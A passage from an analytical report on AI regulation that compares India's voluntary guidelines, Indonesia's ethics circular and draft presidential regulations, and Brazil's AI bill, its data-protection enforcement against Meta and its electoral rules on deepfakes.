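The government defends this arrangement by arguing that India would gain more from spreading AI through farming, health care and small business than from restricting it early. Ravindran's committee expected wide adoption to raise productivity and create jobs, so it wanted to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. A model that reads X-rays and one that approves loans can share the same design but cause quite different harm, and the health and banking authorities know more about each than a new AI regulator would. A licensing system would also burden small firms most, a concern start-ups raised in March 2024.

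A second argument is that nobody has good figures on the harm AI does in India. The committee wanted voluntary reporting to supply them, so that binding rules could follow where the figures justified them. This order is sensible, but it depends on the incident database, and a year after the guidelines the government does not seem to have one running.

Officials have sometimes defended the guidelines as if they were law. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, said that they do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to a news item titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*. But the guidelines are voluntary and can't prohibit any use of AI. If a hospital used an untested model to read X-rays, any legal restriction would have to come from medical device rules or negligence law. In February, a press office summary conceded that "current voluntary frameworks lack legal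 enforceability" and that nobody had settled how developers, deployers and users should share liability.

Some critics want Parliament to act. *The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, urged the government to legislate on AI safety, partly to set an example for other emerging economies. Shaun Philip, who questioned self-assessment in the month the guidelines came out, was concerned more about enforcement than about the lack of a new statute.

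The government's case is strongest where a regulator already supervises the firms that use AI. A bank that adopts a bad credit model has to answer to the Reserve Bank with or without an AI law. The case is much weaker for general-purpose models, which millions of people use for advice on health, money and other matters. No sector regulator is responsible for these models, and the IT Act doesn't clearly cover them.

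### From "not needed" to "warranted"

On 29 April 2026, about two weeks after the government's AI Governance and Economic Group was created, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group was set to take up this gap. It would advocate a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. The guidelines that proposed such a group, issued less than six months earlier, had stated that no separate law was necessary.

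In June Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that the IT law dated from well before the rise of AI and that a new legal framework might be necessary. He wanted it to balance innovation and regulation. On 3 July the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, who had written the foreword to the guidelines, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer. He said his officials could prepare a draft, but he would not predict when a law might come out.

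On 8 October, Vaishnaw said he would ask his department for a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as "the most important point". IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he also stressed deepfakes and skills. He argued that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the risks. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, lists a human-first approach and limits on harm among the themes. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes the paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework.

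These remarks do not specify what kind of law he had in mind. The minister gives industry the main responsibility, so he is unlikely to want a licence for each model. His language fits a framework law better. Engineers would build some of its duties into software, and MeitY would write the detail, much as it wrote the labelling rules in February.

On 23 October, at a conference in New Delhi, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes contrasted this with the government's earlier view that a law covering all sectors was unnecessary. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that consultations on legislation would begin within weeks.

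Vaishnaw's one-month deadline passed on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* had announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

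If that news is part of the reason, the ministry has some grounds to think again. The paper that Vaishnaw described in October centred on deepfakes, skills and responsible use, and labelling videos does nothing about a model that can find flaws in encryption. But the news is a less persuasive reason to hold back a consultation paper, which commits the government to nothing and would be a good way to ask Indian banks and telecom companies what they need. There is also no reason to expect the models to stop changing while MeitY revises its draft.

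India's recent laws have taken very different amounts of time, so it is unclear how long the rest of the process will take. An expert committee began work on the data protection law in 2017. The government withdrew one bill in 2022, Parliament passed another in 2023, and the government issued the rules in 2025. In August 2025, both houses passed MeitY's online gaming bill, which banned games played for money, in two days.

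## Indonesia's ethics circular and its delayed presidential regulation

Indonesia's communications ministry issued an AI ethics circular in December 2023 and promised binding rules that month, but three years later it still relies on the circular. President Prabowo Subianto had apparently not signed the planned regulations by early December 2026. India's IT ministry, by contrast, turned its request for labels on synthetic content into binding rules within four months of publishing a draft.

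### The circular of December 2023

Budi Arie Setiadi, then the communications minister, signed Circular No. 9 of 2023 on AI ethics on 19 December 2023 (Susanto, *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry*, 2023). The government has since renamed his ministry the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, or Komdigi. Antara News' *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI* quotes him as saying the circular is addressed to firms that do AI programming and to public and private operators of electronic systems. "Operators" covers almost anyone who runs a website, an app or a database for other people, including ministries, hospitals, banks and online shops. The programming firms are a much smaller group, those in class 62015 of Indonesia's official list of business activities. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia* describes that class as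 consultancy followed by analysis and programming with AI, such as machine learning or language processing.

The circular sets out nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, protection of personal data, sustainable development, and respect for intellectual property. It also covers how to apply them and who is responsible. Its most specific instruction is for operators not to let AI make decisions that concern people's humanity, a phrase broad enough to include a medical diagnosis or a criminal sentence.

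Firms are not legally required to follow the circular. Nezar Patria, the deputy minister, called it "soft regulation" that complements the Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008, which governs online content and services, and the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022. He admitted that many people had asked the ministry what use the circular was (InfoKomputer's *Kominfo sebut surat edaran tata kelola AI jadi pelengkap UU ITE PDP*). A hospital whose AI system leaks patient records is liable under the data law regardless of the circular.

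The Indonesian circular is milder than the Indian advisories because it does not threaten safe harbour or require reports. To stop a particular product, the ministry used other powers, as in January 2026, when it blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Because neither the circular nor Indonesian law required firms to report on their use of AI, nobody can reliably tell how many follow the nine values.

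InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI terbit Kominfo siapkan regulasi khusus atur AI* reports that Budi Arie called the circular a first step and said the ministry would soon start preparing legally binding rules.

### Banks, schools and online shops

While the ministry worked on those rules, some sector authorities issued their own guidance. The Financial Services Authority (OJK), which licenses and supervises banks, published a code of ethics for AI in financial technology with industry associations in late 2023. In 2025 it added a guide to AI governance for banks. Neither document carries penalties, though the OJK also inspects banks' risk management under binding regulations.

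Three Indonesian legal researchers, Sianturi, Syahrasyid and Setiawan, found that the circular and the banking guide fall short of the comprehensive regulation they think Indonesia needs on accountability for decisions made by algorithms. The gap is narrower for banks than for most firms because bank customers can at least complain to the OJK, whereas someone rejected by a recruitment agency's software has no such authority to turn to.

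Eddymurthy, Malessy and colleagues (2026) report in *Corporate Governance 2026* that seven ministries have signed a different kind of instrument for education, a joint decree with guidelines on the use of AI. A joint decree commits the ministries that sign it to a common line, which is useful because one ministry is responsible for ordinary schools and another for Islamic ones. It binds others less firmly. Local governments run most of Indonesia's state schools, and in 2021 the Supreme Court annulled a joint decree by three ministers on religious dress in those schools because it conflicted with several statutes, including the one on local government. A decree that only recommends good practice is much less likely to end up in court, but headteachers also have less to fear if they disregard it.

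Eddymurthy and colleagues also write that no Indonesian law or regulation specifically governs the use of AI. Regulation No. 19 of 2026, listed in a tracker kept by the law firm MoFo, has been an exception since 8 June 2026. It places binding duties on businesses that use AI in electronic commerce. They must tell consumers when AI has generated, recommended or promoted goods and services, and they must ensure that the information it generates is accurate. Platforms must also keep internal AI controls in proportion to the risk and give people a way to complain about or correct what the AI produced. Indonesia's AI-specific rules therefore place firmer duties on an online shop whose chatbot recommends products than on a hospital that uses software to help with a diagnosis.

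The state's own use of AI is among the least regulated. *AI Use in Indonesia's Criminal Justice System*, a page of the University of Oxford's AI Atlas, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the tools used by police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers, alongside Indonesian systems for traffic enforcement and case management. No binding framework governs these tools, and training is not mandatory.

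### The roadmap for 2026 to 2029

The roadmap, one of Komdigi's two draft regulations, is mainly about building an AI industry. It grew out of a white paper that the ministry released for public consultation in 2025. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, 443 people from government, universities and industry worked on the white paper and the ethics guideline.

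Article 9 of the draft roadmap creates a National AI Coordination Task Force under the communications minister. It would monitor how ministries carry out the roadmap, stop their rules from overlapping and align technical standards so that agencies can exchange data securely. Academics, industry associations and civil society groups would also take part.

Much of the rest of the draft concerns funding. It proposes a sovereign AI fund, which the state asset fund Danantara would run with the investment ministry. The draft would also have investors in strategic projects include plans to develop local talent. Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*, reports that the white paper gave a timeline of 2027 to 2029 for setting up the fund but no amount. The telecoms company Indosat and the consultancy Twimbit separately estimated that Indonesia needs about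 $3.2 billion in computing investment by 2030. The draft also lists projects to start quickly, including food price forecasts, tuberculosis screening and hoax detection.

The roadmap would therefore bind mainly the government. It would affect firms through investment terms and the sector rules that ministries must write after it is published. Meutya Hafid, the communications minister since 2024, told public institutions in October 2025 not to use AI until they had such rules. Any that followed this advice have now waited more than a year.

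### The ethics draft of 27 January 2026

The ethics draft offers more to people worried about harm. Two law firms described the version dated 27 January 2026 in detail. The table follows the lawyer Putri's account in *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Article | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| 6 | Three classes of risk: unacceptable, high and low |
| 7(1) | Unacceptable risk: uses that threaten users' safety and human rights, such as social scoring, or real-time face recognition in public spaces without a legal basis |
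| 7(2) | High risk: systems that use sensitive personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, health, work, education, policing or access to finance |
| 7(3) | Low risk: systems with minimal or no threat, such as a chatbot that gives office hours |
| 9 | Monitoring through self-assessment, incident reports, sector reports and an integrated system |
| 10 | No monitoring duties for sensitive defence and security uses, or for non-commercial research and testing |
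| 11 | Ministries and firms have two years to prepare |
| 12 and 13 | Cooperation with outside groups, and a National AI Ethics Forum that the ministry may set up |

The duties fall on users, on ministries and other public bodies, and on "sector actors", which include data providers, developers, firms that provide access to AI and firms that operate it. Makarim's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a note by another Jakarta law firm, adds that the draft treats anyone who substantially modifies a model as a developer. A hospital that retrains a supplier's model on its own scans could take on a developer's duties as well as an operator's.

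Makarim reads the draft as banning unacceptable uses. If so, face recognition is an odd example, because it counts as unacceptable only "without a legal basis". A police force could avoid the ban by obtaining a regulation that authorises its cameras. The defence and security exemption would leave the ban in place but remove the monitoring that might reveal a breach.

The high-risk class is very wide. The data law's list of sensitive data includes children's data and personal financial data, so a budgeting app or a school's homework app that uses AI would fall into the class even if it made no important decisions about anyone. Makarim's examples, diagnostic support and credit scoring, are more obvious. Firms in this class would also have to carry out the impact assessment that the data law already requires for risky processing. In February 2026 the journalist Kuniawan reported in *Indonesia's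 AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* that experts broadly welcomed the framework but warned of unclear risk definitions and overlapping compliance duties; the homework app illustrates both problems.

The January draft contains little on human oversight. "Governance and human control" is one of eight subjects that a firm's safeguards must cover, but Makarim gives no detail about who has to check what. Patria promised more in August 2026. He said that systems affecting the public would need meaningful human oversight and that algorithms would have to be explainable and auditable, according to *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026). Risky systems would also need assessments from the design stage, and developers would have to disclose information about their models and label AI-made content. He was particularly concerned about AI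 agents, programs that carry out tasks such as payments with little human involvement. Once an agent acts, he said, "a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit". Neither law firm's account of the January text mentions agents, so the ministry may have revised the draft by August, or Patria may have been describing rules it planned to add later.

The data law already gives people the right to object to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. A human reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes could defeat that right, so the detail missing from the January draft matters.

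### Who would check

Under Article 9, supervision would begin with firms assessing their own systems for bias, accountability, privacy and social risks. An earlier draft, from 2025, required firms to report these assessments regularly to the relevant ministry, according to another note by Fitrianggraeni and Putri. According to Putri, the January text instead assigns the regular sector reports to ministries and other institutions. Makarim still advises firms to expect periodic reporting.

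People outside the firm would take part through incident reports, and the ministry has already begun drafting the rules for these, although the parent regulation is unsigned. In September 2026, Ramzy M. and several civil society groups, including the digital-rights organisation SAFEnet, published a response, *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026), which quotes the ministry's draft clauses. Under these, a user could complain to the responsible director general at the ministry or to the company that operates the system, and would have to identify themselves and the company, describe what happened and provide supporting evidence.

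The weak point is the ministry's definition of a "user" as someone who uses the system directly through its interface. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the user is the clerk operating it, and the applicant has no right to report. Ramzy M. proposes extending the definition to anyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. This seems necessary because credit scoring is the type of high-risk use the regulation is meant to cover.

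The groups also want firms to acknowledge a report within 24 hours, give a proper answer within ten working days and normally resolve the matter within 30 days. Firms would have to tell the ministry about a serious incident within three days, even if no one had complained, and keep system logs for five years. Anyone subject to an important AI decision could ask for a human review and receive written reasons within 14 days. These duties resemble parts of the EU's AI Act, which Ramzy M. cites. They would be heavy for a small Indonesian firm because the proposal makes no exception for size.

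The evidence for this is still rough. Ramzy M. cites a media-monitoring project that has recorded at least 123 AI incidents affecting 162 people since 2022. The project depends on what journalists report, and 162 people is very few for a country of more than 280 million. The figure probably reflects the lack of reporting channels more than the amount of harm. Some of the paper's other examples, such as water shortages near data centres in Batam, concern the AI industry's use of resources and would count as AI incidents only under a very broad definition.

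### What a presidential regulation can impose

Makarim found no express sanctions in the January draft. According to Juwita's 2025 report, this is because only laws can impose penalties. Heru Sutadi, who heads the Indonesian ICT Institute, told Juwita that any penalty for misusing AI would have to come from existing statutes such as the electronic transactions and data laws.

The 2011 law on law-making keeps criminal provisions out of presidential regulations, but they can include administrative penalties. In February 2021 President Joko Widodo signed a presidential regulation on Covid-19 vaccination that let authorities fine people who refused a vaccine or withhold social assistance or public services from them. A statute on infectious diseases supported that regulation, and the need for such support limits the penalties a presidential regulation can impose. Under the 2011 law, a presidential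 regulation may contain matters that a statute orders, matters needed to carry out a government regulation, or matters needed to run the government.

No statute orders the president to regulate AI ethics, so the draft seems to rest on the general power to run the government. That power is a secure basis for instructing ministries but a less secure one for fining private companies. A 2019 government regulation on electronic systems already allows Komdigi to warn, fine, suspend or block operators that break certain duties. Komdigi could probably have written some of the ethics duties as details of that regulation and relied on its penalties. It could not have created new fines on its own authority or relaxed the data law, because a presidential regulation ranks below both that law and the 2019 regulation.

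The lack of penalties therefore looks partly like a choice. Hammam Riza, who leads KORIKA, an AI industry and research body that took part in the drafting, argued in September 2025 that "we should not be in a hurry to talk about hard law". VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025) reports that he wanted the government to make fuller use of existing rules and avoid burdening innovation. His argument is reasonable where existing law already applies, since a second penalty for the same data leak would add little. It is weaker for harms that no existing law clearly covers, such as unfair ranking of job applicants by software that uses their data lawfully.

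It also assumes that someone enforces the existing rules. The 2022 data law allows fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue, but it leaves the creation of the supervisory authority to a presidential regulation. That regulation was still a draft in 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*. Sutadi had warned that AI oversight would suffer if the ethics rules came out before the data law was fully working. The ethics draft relies on the data law for its definition of sensitive data and much of its force, so it depends on another regulation that is also unsigned.

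### Missed deadlines

The ministry first hoped to publish the roadmap by mid-2025, and later by October. On 16 July 2025 it announced that it would draft a presidential regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026). In September, Patria told The Jakarta Post that both drafts would reach the State Secretariat by the end of the month and that he aimed to finish the whole process by the end of the year (*AI regulations slated for this year amid talent investment shortage*, 2025).

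In late October Meutya moved the date for the roadmap to early 2026. Juwita quotes her as saying that the ministry had completed the draft in August and that the Law Ministry was checking it against other laws. But in September Patria had said that both texts were still being drafted. In mid-January the broadcaster RRI repeated the early 2026 date for both texts in *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026).

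By late February Kuniawan had reported that the ethics regulation was 90 per cent complete and awaiting the president's signature, two descriptions that are hard to reconcile. In March Batam News Asia's *Indonesia Prepares AI Presidential Regulation to Balance Innovation and Accountability* (2026) again described a regulation in preparation. Both drafts were with the State Secretariat in late June, but on 17 July CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) reported that the government was still preparing the roadmap and the ethics rules.

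On 27 July, Komdigi declared the drafting complete. Patria said the next day that other ministries had finished their review and only the president's approval was missing. Both statements refer to a single regulation on the roadmap and ethics. The government may have merged the two texts, or it may have been using shorthand, since a ministry statement on 17 September again treated them as separate instruments. Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), based on that statement, reported that the government was still preparing the ethics regulations.

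There is no sign that the regulation has been signed since. On 31 October, Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) reported that Patria had called for strong safeguards in two of the sectors the regulation would cover. On 17 November, Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of parliament's Commission I, told fellow legislators that Indonesia still had no AI rules of the kind found in other countries. He was arguing for a statute, but he would probably have mentioned a presidential regulation if one had been signed that autumn.

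Each month of delay also pushes back the end of the preparation period, because Article 11 gives ministries and firms two years to prepare from the day the regulation takes effect. If the president signed it in January 2027 and it took effect at once, that period would run until January 2029, in the last year of the roadmap.

Juwita reported in late June 2026 that US technology companies were pressing the government while the drafts were with the State Secretariat. The article features Meta, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The government was also trying to attract investment in computing infrastructure and talent, which gives companies of that size some influence over the terms. The US government had a separate channel in the trade agreement of 19 February 2026, which includes commitments on cross-border data transfers.

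The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, has made the business case publicly. Its representative Torres wants Indonesia to separate low-risk uses from high-impact ones, keep oversight proportionate and explain how existing consumer and data laws apply to AI. He warns against "prescriptive mandates that stifle innovation". The January draft already meets most of these requests, since it has risk classes, a two-year preparation period and no penalties. The later provisions on labels, model disclosures and audits are probably the most open to dispute. Lobbying may also have had little to do with the delay, because the ministry had been missing its own deadlines for a year before June 2026.

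### From a regulation to a bill

The July statement that the regulation had reached the president also announced plans for a statute. MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to draft a comprehensive AI law once the regulation is in place, and to align it with the data law, the electronic transactions law and a planned cyber security law. The ministry thus intends the regulation as a first framework for the later statute.

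Parliament had wanted a statute earlier. DPR (2026), a January brief by the research service of the House of Representatives, described the presidential regulations as a government priority for the year and noted that Laksono favoured a specific legal framework for AI. Putra reports that Laksono called the matter urgent when his commission asked the legislative body for an AI bill in November, and that he cited Malaysia and Singapore as neighbours with more detailed rules. Singapore is a doubtful example, since it has long relied mainly on voluntary frameworks. Laksono also accepted a place on the medium-term list, and the commission let the legislative body judge how urgent the bill was.

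The timing may depend on the body's requirement that an academic paper already exist. The paper must examine existing laws and justify a new one. Komdigi's white paper and two years of drafting should supply much of the material. If nobody turns them into an academic paper in time, the bill goes on the medium-term list, which runs to 2029, and could wait until the end of this parliament.

In his statement of 17 September, Patria argued for moving in short steps. He said AI develops too fast for a ten-year policy because the government might not be able to change the rules quickly enough, and he gave generative AI as an example of a technology whose power nobody had foreseen. The roadmap therefore covers what he called a five-year period, although 2026 to 2029 is four years and the first is almost over. On 20 September, The Jakarta Post published its editorial against relying solely on decrees.

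The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Patria was defending the length of a plan, and his own ministry wants a statute. The editorial objects to decrees without a law behind them. Parliament could pass a short framework law that creates the duties, fines and supervisor, and leave the list of high-risk uses to a regulation that the president revises every few years. Patria's argument is strong for that list but much weaker for the basic duties, because a bank should be able to explain why it refused a loan whichever model it uses.

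He also assumes that the government can change a regulation quickly, but Indonesia has spent about 17 months on the first version of this one. A statute alone would not prevent such delays. Parliament passed the data law in September 2022, but in 2026 the government was still drafting the regulation to create the law's supervisory authority.

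## Brazil's regulators act while its AI bill waits

Brazil has had an authority to enforce its data protection law since 2020, while Indonesia still has none for its own. In July 2024 Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) used the 2018 law, which does not mention AI, to stop Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. Brazil's AI bill is still waiting for a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, but regulators and courts have already written binding AI rules for elections, courtrooms, medicine and telecoms.

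### What Bill 2338/2023 would do

The Chamber passed a short bill of AI principles in 2021, but critics thought it did too little to protect rights. The Senate asked a commission of jurists to start again, according to *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison of the jurists' bill with the EU's act by the law firm Barbieri Advogados. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the jurists' text in 2023 as Bill 2338.

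The bill sorts AI systems by risk. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, list the uses the bill would ban as excessively risky, including systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, predict from someone's personality or past whether they will commit a crime, or work as autonomous weapons. The bill would also ban live face recognition in public places, with wide exceptions. Police could use it to find missing people, recapture escaped defendants or catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison.

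The bill would allow high-risk uses under stricter duties, including an assessment of their impact on fundamental rights. The high-risk category covers software that decides on hiring and dismissal, school admissions, welfare claims, medical diagnosis or the facts of a court case, and regulators could add to it. Barbieri Advogados notes that the Senate did not fully accept consumer groups' demand to include credit scoring. Brazilians denied credit by a bank's model might therefore have weaker rights than those rejected by hiring software.

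The bill would give everyone a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination from it. People affected by high-risk systems could also demand an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. The right to human review would be new. The 2018 data law already lets people ask for a review of decisions made solely by a machine, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause that would have required a human to carry it out. A firm can therefore use another program to do the review.

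The bill would cap fines at R$50 million (about $8.8 million) or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil. Developers would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they trained on, let copyright holders refuse the use of their works, and pay for commercial use. A network of existing regulators called the SIA would enforce the law. The ANPD would coordinate the network, and bodies such as the central bank would continue to regulate their own fields.

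Senator Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur, the legislator who writes a committee's version of a bill. He removed protections against mass layoffs at the request of the main industry confederation. According to Zanatta and Rielli, he also removed a requirement that developers of generative AI look for foreseeable risks before release, and added a clause allowing only specific legislation to regulate online content where freedom of expression is at stake.

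### Twenty months in the Chamber

Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill had attracted almost 200 amendments before the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a note by the law firm TozziniFreire, calls the approval unanimous. However, the senators held a symbolic vote, so there is no record of who opposed the bill.

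The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee of 33 full members to examine it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, which the digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has summarised.

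By then lawyers had found a constitutional defect in the Senate's text. Article 61 of Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create public bodies or reorganise the federal administration, but a senator had proposed this bill, which gave the ANPD new powers and set up two new councils. The Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not cure such a defect, so any company fined under the law could have raised it in court. In December 2025 the government therefore sent Congress a companion bill that creates the SIA and names the ANPD as its coordinator. The Chamber now has to reconcile the two texts.

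Motta and the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed that Ribeiro would deliver his opinion on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, adds that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. That was a reasonable precaution, since any change the Chamber makes sends the bill back to the senators. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

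Other deputies have drafted bills of their own. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) describes two from February, one of which would require high-impact systems to be certified and registered before operating in Brazil. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a consumer rights bill that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to Bill 2338, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

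President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election on 25 October, but the Congress that takes office in February 2027 will be further to the right. Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, expect it to make any regulation of technology extremely difficult. The right-wing Liberal Party will be the largest in both houses, with 121 of the 513 seats in the Chamber and 28 seats in the Senate. Fleck and Martins say the party will be able to reject bills, but with under a quarter of the Chamber it would need allies. It is also less united on AI than this suggests, since Gomes, who steered the bill through the Senate, is a member.

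The bill had still not moved on 23 November. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blamed deputies aligned with the big technology companies. In his account, they planned to put off the vote for as long as possible and then strip the text of substance, leaving risk classes and copyright to later regulation. The same group had been delaying a bill on competition in digital markets, which reached the Chamber six months after the AI bill. The Chamber nevertheless passed it in early December, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). Lobbying alone therefore doesn't explain the AI bill's delay. The AI bill also covers far more subjects, and in August it still had no rapporteur's opinion for deputies to vote on.

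Neither AI bill will lapse if the Chamber does not vote before February. The Chamber shelves most unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but its rules exempt bills from the Senate or the executive. The special committee would dissolve, however, and the new Chamber would have to appoint another, perhaps with a different rapporteur.

### The order against Meta

On 26 June 2024, a new Meta privacy policy took effect in Brazil, allowing the company to train generative AI on public posts, photos and captions from Facebook and Instagram. Six days later, the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy and stop processing the data, or be fined R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day.

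Brazil's data law lets a company process personal data only on one of the grounds it lists. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which allows a firm to use data without consent if its purpose is lawful and people's rights do not outweigh it. The ANPD's first objection was that users would not have expected this use. Somebody who shared a christening photo with friends in 2015 had no reason to think that the company would train a model on it nine years later. Posts can also reveal a person's religion, health or politics, and the law does not accept legitimate interest as a ground for using such sensitive data.

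The authority found three other probable breaches: Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made it needlessly hard to opt out, and had not protected children's data properly.

The order was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can take before an investigation ends if waiting risks damage that is hard to repair. AI training fits that test well, because one family's photos are hard to remove from a finished model.

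Meta called the order a step backwards for innovation and asked the ANPD to reconsider. In July the authority's board refused, though it gave the company a few more days to prove it had complied. Meta then switched off its generative AI features in Brazil and negotiated. In its compliance plan, Meta said it would notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler opt-out form, and exclude the data of people under 18. The board lifted the order on 30 August 2024 but kept it in place for minors' data until a final decision. Meta began sending the notices in September.

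Meta gave up less than the July headlines suggested. It kept the legal basis that the ANPD had doubted, and the authority accepted clearer notice and an easier opt-out. Most people never opt out, so the company probably lost little of its training data. The fine can't have mattered much either, because at R$50,000 a day it would have taken 1,000 days to reach R$50 million, the data law's ceiling for one infringement. The interruption was a stronger reason to settle, since Meta was preparing to launch its AI assistant in Brazil, which it did that October.

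Even so, the ANPD named the provisions it thought Meta had broken, gave reasons, heard an appeal and changed what a large company did. India's IT ministry could not do this with its advisory four months earlier. Meta could also have gone to court. In January 2025 the ANPD used the same kind of order to stop the company behind the World identity project from paying Brazilians for scans of their irises, and it later took part in Brazil's response to the chatbot Grok.

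Barbieri Advogados sees the Meta and World cases as signs that the ANPD will act against large firms, but regards it as a young institution with few technical staff. The ANPD issued its first significant penalty only in 2023. To strengthen it, the government turned it into a regulatory agency in September 2025 through a provisional measure, a presidential decree with the immediate force of law.

The ANPD is also gaining experience through a regulatory sandbox that began in March 2026 and runs until December. According to TozziniFreire, one of the three participating companies builds security tools for AI agents, another manages railway traffic, and the third makes an AI system for doctors. The companies' duties end with the trial and apply only to them.

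### The electoral court's ban on deepfakes

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, judges disputes about them and writes the detailed rules for each campaign. On 27 February 2024, ahead of that year's municipal elections, it required campaigns to label AI-made material and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even when the person shown has agreed.

If a campaign circulates a forged recording in which a rival for governor admits to buying votes, the candidate who benefits can lose their registration or, after winning, their seat. A platform that doesn't promptly remove the recording shares the liability, even if no court has ordered the removal.

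The TSE tightened these rules in March 2026 for the general election. It banned publishing new AI-made material showing a candidate, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also barred AI providers from letting chatbots recommend candidates, even to users who asked. Startupi described the requirements as immediate and severe for companies, which had no general AI law to go by.

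Oliveira Júnior (2026), in *Sem regras para a IA, a democracia perde força*, argued in July that the delay in regulating AI increased the risk of electoral manipulation. But the Senate's bill would have done little to reduce that risk. Gomes removed threats to the democratic process from the criteria for adding high-risk uses, and his clause on online content leaves the subject to other statutes. The court's rules on campaign deepfakes are much stricter than the bill's.

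No public total seems to exist for the AI-made content that courts and platforms took down during the 2026 campaign. The TSE shares the work with 27 regional courts, and platforms delete many posts without any order, so a count of court orders would cover only some removals. The missing figure matters because these rules, like India's three-hour deadline, give platforms a reason to delete too much. In his victory speech, Lula accused large technology companies of trying to sway the result. Fleck and Martins connect the remark to reports that Meta's moderation fell more heavily on left-wing accounts, including Lula's own campaign page. Nobody has shown that the deepfake rules caused this, but it is hard to rule out without removal figures.

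The TSE has a good legal basis for its rules, but its power has limits. The Elections Law of 1997 lets it issue instructions until 5 March of an election year, after hearing the political parties, but the same article forbids it to restrict rights or create penalties not found in the law. In 2024 some lawyers objected that the duty on platforms contradicted the internet statute of 2014, under which a platform was normally liable for a user's post only if it ignored a court order. The Supreme Court weakened that objection in June 2025 by holding the provision partly unconstitutional. Three of the TSE's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, so some of the judges who make the rules would also hear challenges to them there.

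### Judges, doctors and telecoms firms

The National Justice Council, which supervises Brazil's courts, had a practical reason to regulate AI early. The courts ended 2024 with about 80 million pending cases, and judges were already using chatbots to get through them. In November 2023 the Council began to investigate a federal judge in the state of Acre after one of his rulings cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

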